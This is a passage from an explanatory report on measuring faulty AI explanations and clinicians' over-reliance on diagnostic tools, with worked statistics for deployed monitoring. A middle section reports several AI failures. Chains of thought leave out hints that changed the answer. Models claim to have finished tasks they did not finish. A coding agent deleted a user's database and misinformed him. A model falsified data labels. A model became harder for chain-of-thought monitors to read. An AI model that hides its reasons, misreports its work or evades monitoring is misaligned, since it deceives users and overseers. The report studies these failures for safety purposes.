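A tracker therefore needs to score the explanation as well as the answer. It could then report under-reliance and harmful switches separately for right and wrong explanations, as Morrison and colleagues propose for RAIR and RSR.

### Who can score an explanation

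Researchers define a wrong explanation in different ways. Morrison and colleagues judged each explanation by whether it matched the species the AI had named, not the bird in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler and, as its explanation, showed three similar birds, all Tennessee Warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect because it didn't match the AI's answer. But it showed the right species, and an observant user could have used it to correct the AI.

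It would be clearer to record separately whether the case has the stated feature and whether that feature supports the answer. Ben's explanation fails on the first judgement because his mole's border was smooth, and the trainee's fails on the second. A colleague with the photograph can check the border, but only someone who knows the subject can judge what symmetry means. The trainee's false rule is probably more dangerous for later decisions, since it applies to every mole the trainee sees. Neither judgement shows whether the model used the feature.

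Several researchers separately scored the bird explanations against a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. They discussed doubtful cases and dropped any they couldn't agree on. That's sensible in an experiment, but a hospital can't drop the explanations its dermatologists disagree about, because those may well come from its hardest cases.

Two studies report how well scorers agreed on the related task of judging participants' explanations. Baer and colleagues had two people sort 200 descriptions of a known rule as correct, incorrect or missing. They agreed on 86.5%, for a kappa of .745, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. In the architecture study, a language model's scores for the written descriptions agreed with two human scorers' at 0.755 on a different scale, also with a maximum of 1. These are good results, but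 the scorers had the correct rule or a reference description in front of them, so agreement on real diagnoses would probably be lower. A language model is cheaper than a panel of dermatologists, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the explanation.

Even a good scorer will raise many false alarms if wrong explanations are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 right answers have wrong explanations, and a scorer catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 sound ones. Of the 135 explanations it flags, 45, or a third, would be sound. A second scorer should check the flagged cases before anyone reports a rate.

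Many explanations are only partly wrong. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The classification depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. The researchers shifted the heat map so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the classifications correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The drop between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but with 70% overlap nobody got more than 15 out of 20 right. An explanation that is mostly right can therefore be almost useless, at least for an unfamiliar task with this kind of heat map. Scoring explanations only as right or wrong would hide the difference between partly and completely wrong ones, which a three- or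 four-point scale would preserve.

### Testing users without the AI

To find later errors, a tracker also has to test users on new cases with the AI switched off. It needs a test from before they start using the tool, too. In the architecture experiment, the group given correct explanations was already ahead before using the tool, and without that first test, its lead would have looked like a benefit of the explanations.

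The test should cover the AI's reasons as well as its decisions. In Baer's experiment, 23 of the people shown fully correct heat maps correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications. Only 12 of them named the rule, while nine named a different pattern and two reported none. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, so a wrong description doesn't prove a false belief. Asking users whether they understand the tool is even less useful. Of the participants shown heat maps that were 70% correct, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted its decisions only slightly better than chance.

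Test cases can also target a particular false reason. If the log shows that several trainees read that symmetry is typical of melanoma, the hospital could show them symmetrical harmless moles and lopsided melanomas. Trainees who had adopted the rule would call the harmless moles melanoma and the melanomas harmless. These cases could reveal harm that is hard to see in an overall score, because a false belief about one feature may affect only a few cases in a general test.

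The experiments offer little guidance on how long the effects of wrong explanations last. Participants in the architecture study finished everything, including the final test, in about 15 minutes. They saw either 12 right explanations or 12 wrong ones, while a real tool mixes them. A doctor who sees one false reason among many sound ones might forget it by the next day or see it again every week for a year. She also has training that the participants lacked, and colleagues may correct her. A hospital would need to repeat the test after weeks or months to find out whether false reasons persist.

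## Explanations that misreport the model's reasons or actions

Carla's explanation gave two good reasons for "melanoma", but the model had responded to a ruler. People can find this fault only by testing the model itself, which a developer can do before anyone uses the tool.

### The hint test

The usual experiment plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it. A tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks the question again with a hint towards one option, such as "a professor of dermatology believes the answer is C". If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The tester keeps only those cases and counts the mentions:

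$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option and whose explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions with and without a hint from a professor. Its answer stays the same on 150, changes to the hinted option on 40, and changes to another option on 10. If the explanations for 14 of the 40 answers that changed to the hinted option mention the professor, the faithfulness rate is 14/40, or 35%. The other 26 explanations read as if the model had worked out the answer from the question alone.

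The 10 changes to options other than the hinted one show that some answers shift whenever the wording changes. These changes were split about evenly between two options, so perhaps 5 of the 40 changes to the hinted option were also accidental. An explanation can't be faulted for omitting a hint that had no influence, and without those 5 the rate would be 14/35, or 40%. The test also excludes the 150 unchanged answers, although the hint may have been decisive in some of those too.

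### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert. The features changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they reply. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

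Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with a written hint. By Young's main measure, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it wasn't consistently higher for larger models.

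These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint gave as its source | Acknowledged, main measure | Acknowledged, second method |
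|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can write "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argue for C in a way that conceals how much the opinion influenced its answer. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the second method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the main measure, with 68.3%.

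DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but the difference is poor evidence that the model improved. Young points out that his hints were more explicit and that his judge applied a broader definition. The model may also have been updated between the tests.

The chains of thought mentioned social hints, such as a person's opinion, least often. This is unfortunate for ordinary users such as doctors, who often tell an assistant what they or a colleague think but don't paste stolen answer keys into it.

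Many users see only the reply, not the chain of thought before it. Young found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 similar cases. The model mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of them, and only in the reply in 0.5%.

Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies, but they may leave out the hint because their replies are short. His prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, which could produce replies of little more than "C". This could explain why OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of chains of thought and in none of its replies. A test that asked for reasons in the reply would show how much of this gap is due to suppression.

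### Unmentioned influences in hard diagnoses

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that hint tests are too easy because a model can pick the hinted option without any written working. Its chain of thought may then only justify a choice it has already made. They argued that if the model needs the working to reach its answer, the text should show what influenced it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on hard tasks. In one of them, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 items from a patient's record. The researchers removed one item, such as the patient's sex, and generated up to 2,000 chains of thought with the item and 2,000 without it. They then compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. If the share of right diagnoses is *p*<sub>1</sub> with the item and *p*<sub>0</sub>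 without it, then the item influenced at least this fraction of the right ones:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, *R* is 0.2. At least a fifth of the right diagnoses depend on the patient's sex, so at least a fifth of the chains of thought that led to them should use it. To make sure the model needed its chain of thought, the researchers kept only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis when forced to answer immediately.

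The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an item called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model's chains of thought almost never used either item. A language model labelled whether each chain of thought used an item or only repeated it, a distinction that was needed because models often copy out the whole record before they start reasoning. Its labels matched the researchers' own about 93–95% of the time.

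Bürger and colleagues calculated the 19% and 24% only for patients whose chance of a correct diagnosis fell by more than 8 percentage points when the item was removed. The result therefore means that the explanation left out the patient's sex where it clearly mattered, not that sex influenced a fifth of all diagnoses without being mentioned.

A further experiment tested how the two items influenced the answers. The researchers took chains of thought written without the item and stopped each at the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the item to the record and made the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine item, so most of the influence must have come through the chain of thought, even though the text didn't describe that influence. This is a problem for at least the simple form of Emmons's argument.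 Bürger and colleagues still expect the text to become reliable when a model has to reason at length about the item itself.

The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. A model could also get a perfect score by describing every item in the record as important, although its explanations would be useless to a doctor. Because *R* is an average over many runs, it can't establish whether sex influenced a particular patient's diagnosis.

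### Assistants that misreport their own work

A model's false claims about its actions are easier to catch than false claims about its reasons, because people can check them against a log. They can also do more immediate damage. For example, a Replit coding agent deleted a user's database and misinformed him about whether he could restore it.

Developers publish some figures on this in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that an earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't.

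To estimate how common this was, OpenAI ran a monitor over the models' chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. If it did equally well on real traffic, about 17 of the 21 flags per 1,000 GPT-5 responses were correct and the monitor missed about 3 other deceptive responses, so about 20 in 1,000 were deceptive. But the labelled set may well have contained a higher share of deceptive responses than real traffic does, in which case more of the 21 flags were false alarms.

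Some of the flagged behaviour was minor, such as not citing sources when told to, often when no relevant source existed. The monitor also depends on the chain of thought to reveal the deception. If a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced the model, as Qwen3-8B's did with the patient's sex, a monitor will probably miss that influence. The 2.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 gave unfaithful reasons.

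Tests designed to provoke false reports give much higher rates. When OpenAI broke the browsing tools, o3's responses were deceptive 61% of the time and GPT-5's 11%. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, the rates were 47% and 17%. In these tests an honest report would have to admit failure, a situation that is rarer in ordinary use.

OpenAI has since tried to forecast the rates before it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company took conversations from an earlier model's traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It uses the estimates mainly to look for large increases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in some categories and less in others. OpenAI warns that these estimates are probably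 biased, because when GPT-5.4 rewrote its own replies, the rates differed from those in the real traffic. In a separate check on its employees' coding tasks, the company found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though it had done work that already existed.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the most detailed figures also come from employees' coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company reran the last step of 54,218 past tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. This category includes overstated confidence and false claims of success, but also other misbehaviour, so the 13.62% isn't a rate of false reports and can't be compared with GPT-5's 2.1%.

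In coding tests built to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI says it doesn't expect the coding rates to match those in real use.

OpenAI made all of these measurements on its own products, and it chose the conversations, defined the categories and built the monitors. The Astra card also reports tests by outside organisations, including the evaluation company Apollo Research, which looked for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra also repeated the false claims to a person in answer to some follow-up questions. But Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might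 be in a test and Apollo had only three days.

### The decline in Astra's monitorability

Most of these rates depend on the chain of thought containing evidence that the monitor can find. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with Astra's release, that Astra had lower "monitorability" than Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to work out what the model did, or what influenced it, from the text it produces. OpenAI found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

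The company added that its findings were largely based on tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The system card also reports a decline in tests without that instruction, which weakens the first caveat. Astra tended to write shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. Most, but not all, of the gap closed when the two models' chains of thought were equally long.

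One test where it remained was "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", a version of the hint test. The planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final replies, however, cited the cue more often than Sol's did. That may be an improvement for patients, who read the reply, even though anyone monitoring the chain of thought has less information about what influenced the answer.

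The decline also complicates the comparison between the two models. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, Astra would receive fewer flags even if it misbehaved just as often. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since many serious violations would show up in the model's actions, but overstated confidence could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

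### Whether unfaithful explanations cause user errors

A hospital can't tell from a low faithfulness rate how many of its doctors were misled. In the thyroid experiment, the unmentioned items had helped the model reach the right diagnosis, so a doctor would have been right to accept it. Anna's explanation was faithful but supported a wrong answer.

The number of unfaithful explanations can be very different from the number of users they mislead. In an invented example, a tool gives 1,000 answers, and in 100 of them the explanation leaves out the factor that decided the answer. Of those 100 answers, 20 are wrong. Users would accept 5 of the wrong answers without explanations, but they accept 8 with them. The unfaithful explanations have therefore misled 3 users, although a perfect faithfulness test would count 100 failures. If the other 900 answers include 60 wrong ones with faithful explanations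 that are just as persuasive, those explanations mislead another 9 users, and making every explanation faithful would not prevent this.

Of the user experiments described so far, Baer's comes closest to testing whether unfaithful explanations increase over-reliance. People became worse at predicting the AI's classifications as the heat maps became less faithful. But they never had to decide whether to accept an answer, so the experiment doesn't show an increase in over-reliance.

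Sadeghi's participants did have to decide, and explanations seemed to make them more likely to switch to the system's answer. The system's answers were random, so explanations based on similar people could not have been faithful. But the study had no faithful explanations for comparison, so the effect may come from explanations in general.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps that could have exposed the model's bias did little to help clinicians. This suggests that revealing the real cause may not be enough. Users also have to notice it and understand why it is a bad one.

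The most worrying case is probably when the hint comes from the user. Suppose a doctor asks about a mole, "This looks benign to me, do you agree?" The assistant answers "benign" because she suggested it, but explains that the mole is symmetrical. She may take this as a second opinion and drop her plan for a biopsy, even though the assistant has only repeated her own opinion and added a reason. If the assistant had said that her view influenced its answer, she might have given the answer less weight.

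The studies of hints and removed items can't confirm this, because they tested models without users. OpenAI's monitors label what a model wrote but don't measure how it affected users. A classifier could search users' later messages for signs that they had been misled, but only an experiment with people could show that the explanation was responsible. It could show people the same wrong answer with two explanations that differ only in whether they disclose the hint. The result might depend on the hint. Most people would presumably reject a diagnosis based on a ruler in the photograph, but they might be more likely to accept an answer if they learned that a Stanford professor had suggested it.

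## Monitoring error rates in deployed systems

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool every day can't choose its cases or know the right answers in advance. It may wait months to learn which decisions were right, and it has to keep monitoring for as long as it uses the tool.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors have begun to accept more of the skin tool's wrong answers. Its monitor has to record every decision, add the outcome label when one arrives, select the cases in which the tool was wrong, and calculate the over-reliance rate. It then compares this rate with the rate from an earlier period. If the difference exceeds a limit the hospital set in advance, the monitor alerts someone who can find out why.

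### What to log

The table shows a record of Anna's visit, with some invented details.

| Item | Entry | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Benign", 87% confidence | Nobody can establish later whether the tool was wrong |
| Explanation, exactly as shown | "The mole is symmetrical and has a single colour" | Reviewers can't judge it |
| Versions | Model 3.2, instructions 14, display 5 | A software update can look like a change in the doctors |
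| First judgement | Suspicious | Harmful switches and shared errors become one number |
| Final decision | Benign, sent home | The monitor can't count acceptances |
| Time from display to decision | 14 seconds | A doctor who had time to read the explanation looks the same as one who didn't |
| Outcome label, with source and date | Melanoma, biopsy, 12 months later | The monitor can't tell whether accepting the answer was a mistake |

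The system should save each explanation when it appears on the screen. A language model can give different reasons each time it runs, so running it again later may not reproduce what the user read.

The log should also record whether the output was displayed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a death at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which Penda's tool, AI Consult, had produced several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the system didn't yet track acknowledgements or reliably display red alerts.

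First judgements are easier to get from some tools than others. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes after she has typed them, so the notes before an alert serve as her first judgement. But as clinicians got used to AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first check was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they had learned what it would flag. This may well be an improvement, but it means that the notes don't show what a clinician would have thought if she had never used the tool.

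### Why the overall error rate is a poor alarm

The simplest alarm, which would go off when doctors make more wrong decisions, can miss a rise in over-reliance. Suppose doctors make 10,000 decisions with a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. They accept 200 of its 500 wrong answers and, for simplicity, all of its right ones. The supplier then releases a version that is wrong in only 4% of cases but writes more convincing explanations, and in the next 10,000 decisions doctors accept 200 of its 400 wrong answers. The overall error rate is 2% both times, so the alarm would not go off, even though the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong answers that doctors accept) has risen from 40% to 50%. If it had stayed at 40%, doctors would have accepted only 160 wrong answers, so the increase in over-reliance has cancelled the whole benefit of the better model.

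The overall error rate can also rise without any change in how people use the tool, for instance when a clinic starts to receive harder cases. And it can fall while over-reliance rises, as in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with and without explanations.

Calculating the over-reliance rate only among cases where the AI was wrong keeps changes in the tool's accuracy from hiding changes in how doctors respond to it. The hospital should also track how often doctors reject correct AI answers, because doctors who ignore the tool completely would have an over-reliance rate close to zero.

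The tool's accuracy isn't a substitute for either rate. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that audit patient records. Two were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's to reach the same target of 76%.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Calculating the over-reliance rate requires knowing which AI answers were wrong. A biopsy result may take a week, while a melanoma that a doctor missed may take a year to be discovered. Last month's figures therefore tend to look better than last year's, because fewer of last month's mistakes have been found. A fair comparison allows the same amount of time for finding mistakes in each month's decisions, for example by counting only what the hospital knew six months after each decision. With that six-month window, the March figure is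 ready in September.

Some labels never arrive, however long the wait, and their absence can hide over-reliance. Suppose the skin tool answers "benign" 8,000 times and is wrong in 100 of those cases. Doctors reject the answer in 500 cases and order biopsies, which find 60 melanomas. They send the other 7,500 patients home without biopsies, including 40 with melanoma. The doctors accepted 40 of the 100 wrong answers, so the true over-reliance rate is 40%. If none of the 40 patients comes back, the log contains only the 60 wrong answers that doctors caught, and the over-reliance rate appears to be zero. If 10 come back within the year, it appears to be 10/70, or 14%.

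If the doctors become more trusting, they might accept 50 of the 100 wrong answers. If no patients return, the log will contain the 50 errors the doctors caught and none of the 50 they accepted. The hospital would conclude that its doctors were catching every error and that the tool had become more accurate.

When the system wrongly answers "melanoma", the bias is in the opposite direction. A doctor who accepts the answer orders a biopsy, which reveals the mistake, but a doctor who rejects it usually doesn't order one. Almost every known error of this kind is therefore one that a doctor accepted, so the apparent over-reliance rate is close to 100%. If the hospital combines both kinds of error, the combined rate will mostly reflect how many there are of each.

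Asking patients how they are doing doesn't solve this. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, but Korom and colleagues had outcome data for only about 38% of visits. Patients whom clinicians had given inappropriate medicines were also less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied if they got the medicines they felt they needed. A monitor that assumed well-treated patients don't seek care elsewhere would have rated the inappropriate prescribing as better treatment.

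### Correcting the rate with random audits

The remedy is to choose some cases at random, whatever the doctor decided, and find out the right answer. In the example, the hospital could audit 750 of the 7,500 patients whom doctors sent home. It would expect to find 4 of the 40 missed melanomas. Each patient had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each melanoma found represents ten, which gives an estimate of 40 accepted errors. Biopsies found another 60 errors, so doctors accepted an estimated 40 out of 100, which matches the correct rate of 40%.

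The estimate is right on average, but a single audit can be far from the true value. Finding 4 melanomas among 750 patients is compatible with about 11 to 102 among all 7,500, so the over-reliance rate could be between 15% and 63%.

The hospital can learn more from the same number of audits by selecting a larger share of the cases where errors are likely, such as those with low model confidence. It then has to log each case's chance of selection so that it can weight the results correctly. It also has to audit some of the other cases, because some of the tool's worst errors may occur at high confidence. If it audits only 1 in 40 of these other cases, a single melanoma among them counts as 40 and can double the estimate.

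Auditors can't remove thousands of harmless-looking moles to complete a data set, but they can invite patients back for a second examination or have specialists review the photographs. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a language-model tool for health workers at two Nigerian clinics. This costs more than reviewing notes, but it can reveal symptoms that the health worker didn't notice and so didn't record.

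In Penda's evaluation, 108 physicians used notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. For about a quarter of the visits, two physicians gave independent ratings. Their agreement on whether the clinician had made an error was poor, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29, despite training, worked examples and regular meetings to discuss difficulties.

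Such disagreement can bias the estimated error rate as well as add noise. Suppose auditors review 1,000 AI answers, of which 50 are wrong. They correctly mark 40 of these as wrong, but also mark 48 right answers as wrong. Doctors had accepted 40% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so they had accepted 16 of the 40 and about 43 of the 48. The audit would put the over-reliance rate at 59/88, or 67%, when it was really 40%. As with scoring explanations, a second check of everything marked as wrong would remove much of this error, and here it would take only 88 extra reviews.

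Language models can score far more cases than physicians can. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a model that knows the final diagnosis scores every decision, and clinicians score a sample to correct the model's rates.

 

The models' ratings may be biased, however. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, AI Consult appeared to reduce treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% when the physicians rated them. AI Consult runs on a related model, GPT-4o, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate favorably.

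### Control charts and sequential tests

Even if every label is correct, the over-reliance rate will vary from month to month by chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring should use statistical tests with known false-alarm rates. The hospital would decide beforehand how large a decline it can accept, and the test would check for a larger one. They write about the model's accuracy, but the same approach works for its users' behaviour.

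A control chart plots a rate over time between an upper and a lower limit. The team treats points between the limits as ordinary variation and investigates any point outside them. The usual limits are

$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the normal over-reliance rate and *n* is the number of wrong AI answers in the month. With a normal rate of 40% and 100 wrong answers a month, the limits are about 25% and 55%. Chance alone will rarely push a month outside them. But if the true rate rises to 50%, each month has only about an 18% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the team would wait five or six months on average for an alarm.

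A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, usually finds small, lasting changes sooner because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. In this example, it could add 0.55 to a running total for each wrong answer that a doctor accepts and subtract 0.45 for each one she catches, without letting the total fall below zero. The total tends to drift down if the rate is 40% and up if it is 50%. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a set threshold. The team can choose the threshold by checking how often it would have caused false alarms in past data.

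Teams often look at the data repeatedly and run an ordinary test each time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, a team that tests new data every month has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. After each wrong AI answer, the team updates the ratio

$$L = \left(\frac{0.5}{0.4}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\right)^{c}$$

where *a* is the number of wrong answers accepted so far and *c* is the number caught. *L* measures how much better a rate of 50% explains the results than a rate of 40%. For a false-alarm rate of about 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the team raises the alarm when *L* reaches 16 and concludes that there was no rise when it falls to 0.21. If doctors have accepted 50 of 95 wrong answers, *L* is about 19, and the alarm goes off.

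When the true rate is 50%, this test needs about 93 wrong answers on average to reach a decision, while a comparable test with a fixed sample size needs about 151. The sequential test suits a known change, such as a new version of the explanations, because the team can start counting on the day of the update. The test ends once it reaches a decision, so the hospital still needs a control chart to detect later changes.

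### How many wrong answers a monitor needs

Many hospitals won't know their normal rate precisely and will have to compare two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the 5% significance level, each period needs this many wrong AI answers:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

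Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 40% to 50%, *n* is about 388. *n* counts only wrong answers, so the hospital has to collect many right ones as well to reach it. The last column assumes 1,000 decisions a month.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Decisions needed in each period | Time needed for each period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,940 | 2 months |
| 5% | 7,760 | 8 months |
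| 2% | 19,400 | 19 months |

A more accurate tool is therefore harder to monitor. In 19 months, the supplier may well have replaced the model more than once, so the hospital would be averaging over several tools. The delay before labels arrive adds to the 19 months.

The extra harm also builds up more slowly when the tool is more accurate. If the share of wrong answers that doctors accept rises from 40% to 50%, they accept 20 more errors per 1,000 decisions with a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, but only 2 more with one that is wrong 2% of the time. By the time the monitor has collected its 388 wrong answers, doctors have accepted about 39 extra errors in either case. With the more accurate tool, those errors accumulate over a much longer period, during which the change goes undetected.

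Detecting the same rise in over-reliance from the overall error rate would take even longer. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and doctors accept every right answer, the rise moves the overall error rate from 2% to 2.5%. Detecting that change takes about 13,800 decisions per period instead of 7,760. If doctors also reject 10% of the right answers, it takes about 65,000, because those rejections make up most of the errors.

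All of these figures assume that decisions are independent, but one trusting doctor may accept dozens of wrong answers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) multiplied its trial's sample size by 1.5 to allow for similarities between patients of the same clinician. With the same allowance, the hospital would need 582 wrong answers per period, or 29,100 decisions with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. The right allowance could be larger, because doctors may differ more in how they use AI than their patients differ in how they recover.

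A hospital can shorten the wait by looking only for larger increases. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, for example, takes only about 97 wrong answers per period. Several hospitals could also pool their records if they use the same version of the tool. Or a hospital could regularly test doctors on old cases that the tool got wrong, though they may be more careful when they know it is a test.

### What deployed monitors measure

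Penda's main indicator, the "left in red" rate, avoids the label problem because it doesn't use labels. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes at several points in a visit and returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow is advisory, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, although she can keep her decision. If she changes it, the tool checks again. The "left in red" rate is the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red.

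Penda gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging its responses without showing them. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the others.

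The rate is available immediately for every visit, and it showed that clinicians were missing or ignoring alerts. It is also somewhat related to the quality of care. The physician panel found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits in which the diagnosis was left in red and 20.5% of those left in green. But errors in the choice of tests were about as common in visits left in red (29.4%) as in those left in green (30.7%).

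The "left in red" rate measures whether clinicians cleared the tool's alerts, so it can't detect over-reliance. If a clinician replaces a correct treatment because of a wrong alert, the next check may well be green, and the harmful switch counts as an improvement. Ranking clinicians by this rate rewards them for clearing alerts, even wrong ones. On balance, following the alerts more often seems to have helped, since clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

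Penda also let clinicians rate responses with a thumbs up or down. They rated 12.5% of responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. These ratings can't reveal many misled users, because a clinician who believes a wrong alert has no reason to give it a thumbs down.

Agweyu and colleagues came closer to counting over-reliance in their randomised trial of a later version of AI Consult. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The over-reliance rate for red alerts would be the share of the 42 bad outputs that clinicians followed, but with so few cases its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. If 4.2% of outputs were bad, experts would have to review more than 9,000 red alerts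 in each period to detect a rise in the over-reliance rate from 40% to 50%.

Patient outcomes are an even less sensitive measure. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit of a tool in African primary care, compared clinicians' notes before and after they saw the tool's output. Clinicians removed all of the risk in their original notes in 118 visits (8.0%). The audit also reports that they adopted harmful and beneficial outputs at different rates. To detect such a difference, a monitoring system must keep both versions of the notes, and someone must judge the advice.

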